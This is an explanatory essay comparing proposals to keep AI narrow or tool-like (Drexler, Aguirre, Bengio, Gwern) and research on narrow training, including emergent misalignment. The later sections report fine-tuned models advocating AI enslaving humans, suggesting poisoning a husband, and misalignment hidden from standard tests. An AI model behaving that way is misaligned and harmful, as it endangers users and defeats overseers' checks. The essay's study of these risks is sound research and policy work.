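Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out the earliest detailed version. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected that safety researchers pictured advanced AI as a mind with goals, although companies build products that perform tasks. He expected companies to keep adding products until AI services covered nearly everything people want done, including developing new services. He called the result Comprehensive AI Services. A customer with a new problem would use the development services to design, test and deliver a program for that problem only. In his slides for a 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler wrote that the "C" served the same function as the "G" in AGI.

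Drexler's main example was translation. An excellent translator might need extensive knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology. But each job begins with one text and ends with another, and a program built to do that well and efficiently does not need money, power or survival. Drexler would therefore limit the program's task but not its knowledge. Such a translator would be narrow by the White House's 2016 definition, even with very broad knowledge.

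He described the framework as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The descriptive part was a forecast that companies would build AI this way anyway, because services could do everything a self-modifying agent could, and the incentive to build the agent was "remarkably small". In the prescriptive part, he suggested guidelines under which developers should stick to services. Companies would give up almost nothing by following the guidelines if the forecast was right, but if it was wrong, the guidelines would have to hold back companies that had good commercial reasons to ignore them.

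OpenAI announced GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted events quite well, though language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated. That judgment is generous, because his safety case relied on separate programs, each with limited abilities that engineers could test before release. Customers still buy help with particular tasks, but the same network now translates, writes code and ranks job applicants.

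### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, did not expect the market to choose safe designs. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defined AGI by its high autonomy, generality and intelligence (skill at cognitive tasks). He thought the worst dangers came from systems with all three properties. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent but does only one job. GPT-4 is general but does little without a person. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre wanted companies to build "Tool AI", which could be very powerful as long as it lacked at least one of the properties or stayed under reliable human control.

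He proposed two kinds of rule. To prevent superintelligence, governments would ban any system that took more than 10²⁷ operations to train or that used more than 10²⁰ operations a second when running. Below those caps, a system's obligations would depend on how many of the three properties it had:

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
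| Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the use; possibly a safety case |
| Strong in two | Register with the national authority | A safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Get approval for a safety and security plan | Guarantees that the system is safe and controllable, including an off switch nobody can remove |
| Above either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the risk of serious harm is below an agreed limit. The prohibition would last until countries agreed to lift it.

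A company would also be strictly liable for harm caused by a system with all three properties, and a victim could recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible. Ordinary fault rules would still apply to systems that are weak, narrow or passive, and to systems well below the caps.

This arrangement would leave a simple CV screener in the first row, where Aguirre would require nothing of its developer. That fits his aim of preventing people from losing control of AI, but it means his tiers could only supplement laws on discrimination and other everyday harms.

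### A prohibition, and a scientist that doesn't act

On 22 October 2025 Aguirre's institute, the Future of Life Institute, published a much shorter proposal for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories on the first day, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The number later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

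The statement is short enough for people who agree on little else to sign, but it contains no compute cap and names nobody to decide when scientists have reached consensus. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that greatly outperforms all people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Read literally, that definition would permit a machine far better than anyone at AI research and hacking but at little else. Aguirre's caps would at least apply to such a machine if its developer used enough computing power.

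Yoshua Bengio, who also signed, has proposed restricting AI's autonomy but not its breadth. In a paper published in February 2025, he and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI" with two parts. The first would propose theories to explain its observations, and the second would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would treat a sentence in its training text as evidence that somebody wrote it, rather than accept the sentence as true or learn to imitate its author. It would have no goals in the world. Bengio also wanted to use it as a guard for AI agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if the chance was too high. In June 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

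A Scientist AI would be as general as its designers could make it, so a law against generality would forbid it. But a user could easily turn it into part of an agent. A short program could ask it which action would most probably achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. The whole system would then be pursuing a goal, even though the model was only answering questions. Any rule that relies on the model's passivity therefore has to cover what people build around it.

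### Would tools lose to agents?

The best-known economic objection predates all these proposals. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that tools would lose out to agents for two reasons.

A tool has to wait for a person. If each step of a job takes ten seconds of computing and five minutes of a person's attention, removing the person makes the work 31 times as fast. In stock trading, where milliseconds matter, a program that only recommends trades is nearly worthless compared with one that makes them.

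Agents can also become more intelligent than passive systems. A passive system learns from whatever data its developers provide, while an agent can choose which experiment to run, which document to read next or which calculation to spend more time on. Gwern concluded that even someone who only wanted good answers would do better with a system that could act to find them.

Developments since then have mostly supported Gwern, because companies have been eager to use AI agents, especially to write software. Programming suits agents unusually well, though, because a computer can check much of the work. Hospitals and courts have more reason to keep a person involved.

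Drexler had a partial answer. He argued that people could guide AI research and check finished products without slowing down the fast, routine experiments in between. He also thought competition gave leaders little reason to hand strategic decisions to machines, because they could get excellent advice from a machine and still decide for themselves. That is plausible for a government planning its defences, but less so for an investor who only wants more money and would gladly let an agent earn it unsupervised.

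Aguirre's reply is stronger because he accepts that the pressure exists and would use the law to change it. Suppose an agent would earn a company $50 million a year more than a tool but had a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million a year

Under strict liability, the company should choose the tool. If victims had to prove fault and succeeded only a quarter of the time, the company would expect to pay $25 million and should choose the agent. Strict liability works only if the company can pay. A company worth $1 billion would go bankrupt before paying in full, so its expected loss is only $10 million, and it again has reason to choose the agent. Aguirre would add personal liability for executives in cases of gross negligence, which would help somewhat.

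*Keep the Future Human* also argues that Tool AI would still be an enormous industry. This is probably right, but it doesn't answer Gwern's point that agents would earn even more. Companies and countries would accept the lower earnings only if they believed their rivals had to do the same.

### Could anyone enforce a cap?

Aguirre compares AI chips to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to make. One company, ASML, builds the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of them. Governments could therefore enforce a cap through a handful of firms, and could also require security features in the chips. For example, a chip might need a new digital licence after each set amount of computation, and stop working without one.

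A chip could also prove roughly where it is. An inspector sends it a message, and the chip returns the message with a digital signature that only that chip can produce. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no software can make a signal travel faster, so if the answer comes back within one millisecond, the chip can't be more than 150 kilometres away.

The harder problem is to choose a cap that stays useful. Aguirre himself notes that developers of image recognition systems have needed about 2.5 times less computation each year to reach the same performance. If that rate applied to the most capable models, then after five years a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁷ operations with

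10²⁷ ÷ 2.5⁵ ≈ 10²⁵

Aguirre concedes that a cap would not be useful for long in that case. The cap was also loose from the start. In 2025 he estimated that training models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini took about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, at most a tenth of his limit.

The limit on running speed is also hard to interpret. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second to keep up with a person reading or writing. His cap of 10²⁰ would allow one system to run between 10,000 and 100,000 such models at once, as many as a large corporation has employees. But he also estimates that OpenAI's o3, on its most expensive setting, needed about 10²⁰ operations a second to solve puzzles as fast as a person, so the cap would allow only one copy of o3 running at that setting.

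Governments could lower the caps as methods improved, but each reduction would affect more ordinary computers and require closer surveillance, which Aguirre lists as a drawback. OpenAI's proposal to limit measured capability would avoid having to keep revising a compute limit, but developers could game the measurements. International agreement may be the largest obstacle. Aguirre thinks the United States and China would each first have to conclude, for their own reasons, that they could not control a superintelligence. A treaty could then reassure each about the other, but it could not persuade a government that still expected to win the race.

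### Can engineers build a strong narrow model?

These policies would sacrifice much less if developers could build an excellent tool for one job without first building a general system. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) looks for cases where this is impossible.

The experiment used an artificial task based on parity, whether a list of ones and zeros contains an odd or even number of ones. Each input had 64 digits and four switches. Each switch stood for four particular digits, and the network had to discover which. When one switch was on, the right answer was the parity of its four digits, and when all four were on, it was the parity of all 16 digits they stood for.

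The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four easy tasks and the hard one, and 27 learned the hard task, though it made up only a fifth of the examples. They then trained 40 networks on the hard task alone, and none learned it, even after two billion examples.

There are about 635,000 ways to choose four digits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network trained on the easy tasks can learn four small parities and then combine the answers. Without those tasks, it has to find all 16 digits at once, with almost no feedback on its progress. Some real skills may also depend on simpler ones. A model might need arithmetic and ordinary language before it could learn to audit a company's accounts. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that nobody has to train a self-driving car on a library of text.

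If breadth is necessary for training, engineers could still build a general model and cut it down afterwards. One method is pruning, which removes the parts of a network that matter least for the chosen job. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks, then tried to remove the skill for one family. The two skills were often entangled. After they pruned as much as they could without losing the skill they wanted, a little extra training often restored part of the one they had tried to remove.

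They got a better result by first retraining the network on the wanted task with a penalty for every neuron it used:

total penalty = error on the task + λ × Σ (size of each neuron's connections)

The number λ sets how much the second part counts. Neurons that contribute little to the task shrink towards zero, and engineers can then delete them. In the parity networks, this removed the unwanted skill so thoroughly that brief retraining did not restore it.

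The researchers then tried more realistic tasks. Pruning a general network to recognise only even handwritten digits produced smaller models from less data than either training a new network or distilling a larger one's answers. The same was true when they specialised a Llama language model with about a billion parameters in Python code. But once the Llama model had some further training, deleting parts of it at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. The researchers evidently had not found a separate set of "Python neurons" to keep. They also didn't test what else the pruned model could still do, so they didn't show that it had become narrower.

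Filtering the training data looks more promising when the aim is to remove one dangerous subject. In August 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported removing text related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models performed about as well on other tasks, and they still did poorly on the filtered subject after further training on 300 million word fragments of text about it. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. In January 2026 Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered out individual word fragments instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model was as poor at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation.

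Filtering of this kind leaves a gap in a general model but comes nowhere near making it narrow. Filtering may still be the better choice for a government worried about weapons, because customers lose very little.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The most common way to specialise a model is to fine-tune it on examples of one job. In February 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues reported that this can change a model's behaviour far outside that job. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model's responses then included a claim that AI should enslave humans and, in reply to a user's complaint about her husband, a suggestion of muffins laced with antifreeze. The researchers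 called this effect emergent misalignment.

They compared several versions:

| Model | Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% on selected questions, 5.9% on a larger set |
| GPT-4o | None | Almost none |
| GPT-4o | Secure code | No broad misalignment |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code that the user wanted for teaching | No broad misalignment |
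| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Insecure code | Some, but fewer than GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o mini | Insecure code | None, unless the question asked for code |

The comparison with secure code shows that not all training on programming has this effect. The teaching version is even more informative, because the flawed code was much the same and only the reason for it had changed. Betley and colleagues also tested models trained to accept harmful requests, which gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the models trained on insecure code.

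The lower figure of 5.9 percent is the better guide to how often this happens, because the researchers had picked the other questions for their interesting answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) confirmed the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both very large. The effect appeared late in training, and in five of the seven cases where it occurred, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the skill the model was supposed to learn.

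One of the two main explanations is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and bad examples make it more likely to play a bad one. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI with wrong advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. Correct advice did not produce it. Inside the model they found a pattern of activity that they linked to toxic characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar patterns in open models to stories about villains and domination.

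Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to an evil character. They used the model's representations from before fine-tuning to measure how similar each test question was to the fine-tuning examples. The more similar a question was, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Changing the format of the examples from advice to code, or the reverse, with the same content cut misalignment by about half on average.

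The experiments at OpenAI are good evidence that the toxic pattern affects behaviour, while Li and colleagues explain better why some questions bring it out and others don't. Nobody has settled the dispute, partly because the rival groups used different models and data. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets under the same conditions. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible), the models' averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. The two newest models changed least. That may reflect better training, but the fine-tuning method left much of the network untouched in the model that scored 0.001.

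A company that fine-tunes a general model on careless hiring decisions therefore can't assume that only the model's hiring decisions will suffer, and it might not notice the damage. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user said he was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. Mixing in good recipes had hidden the problem from the usual tests without removing it.

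This means that giving a model a bounded task, as Drexler proposes, is not enough to limit its behaviour. A translation service built on a general model still contains everything else the model learned.

### Where specialists still win

Specialised systems still lead in some fields, so Michaud and colleagues are too sweeping when they write that the best AI systems in any field are now general ones. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 known protein structures, and specialised successors have continued to lead the field. Its weather model GenCast, trained on four decades of weather records, beat the leading European forecasting system on 97 percent of 1,320 measures in 2024. The European system is conventional physics software, not a chatbot, but a language model has no comparable way to turn raw measurements into a global forecast. Chess engines also remain far ahead of chatbots.

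General models have mostly outperformed specialised ones where people work in words or symbols. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft, using only better prompts, got GPT-4 to score 90.2 percent on a set of medical exam questions, above the 86.5 percent scored by Google's specialised Med-PaLM 2. In 2024 DeepMind needed two specialised programs, and people to translate the problems into formal language, to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later a version of its general-purpose Gemini model reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary English.

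A ban on general systems would therefore do little harm to a weather service but a great deal to a law firm or a software company. Keeping narrow tools separate would also take some effort, because a general-purpose agent can run AlphaFold or a chess engine as easily as a person can. Every good narrow tool therefore adds to what a general system can do.
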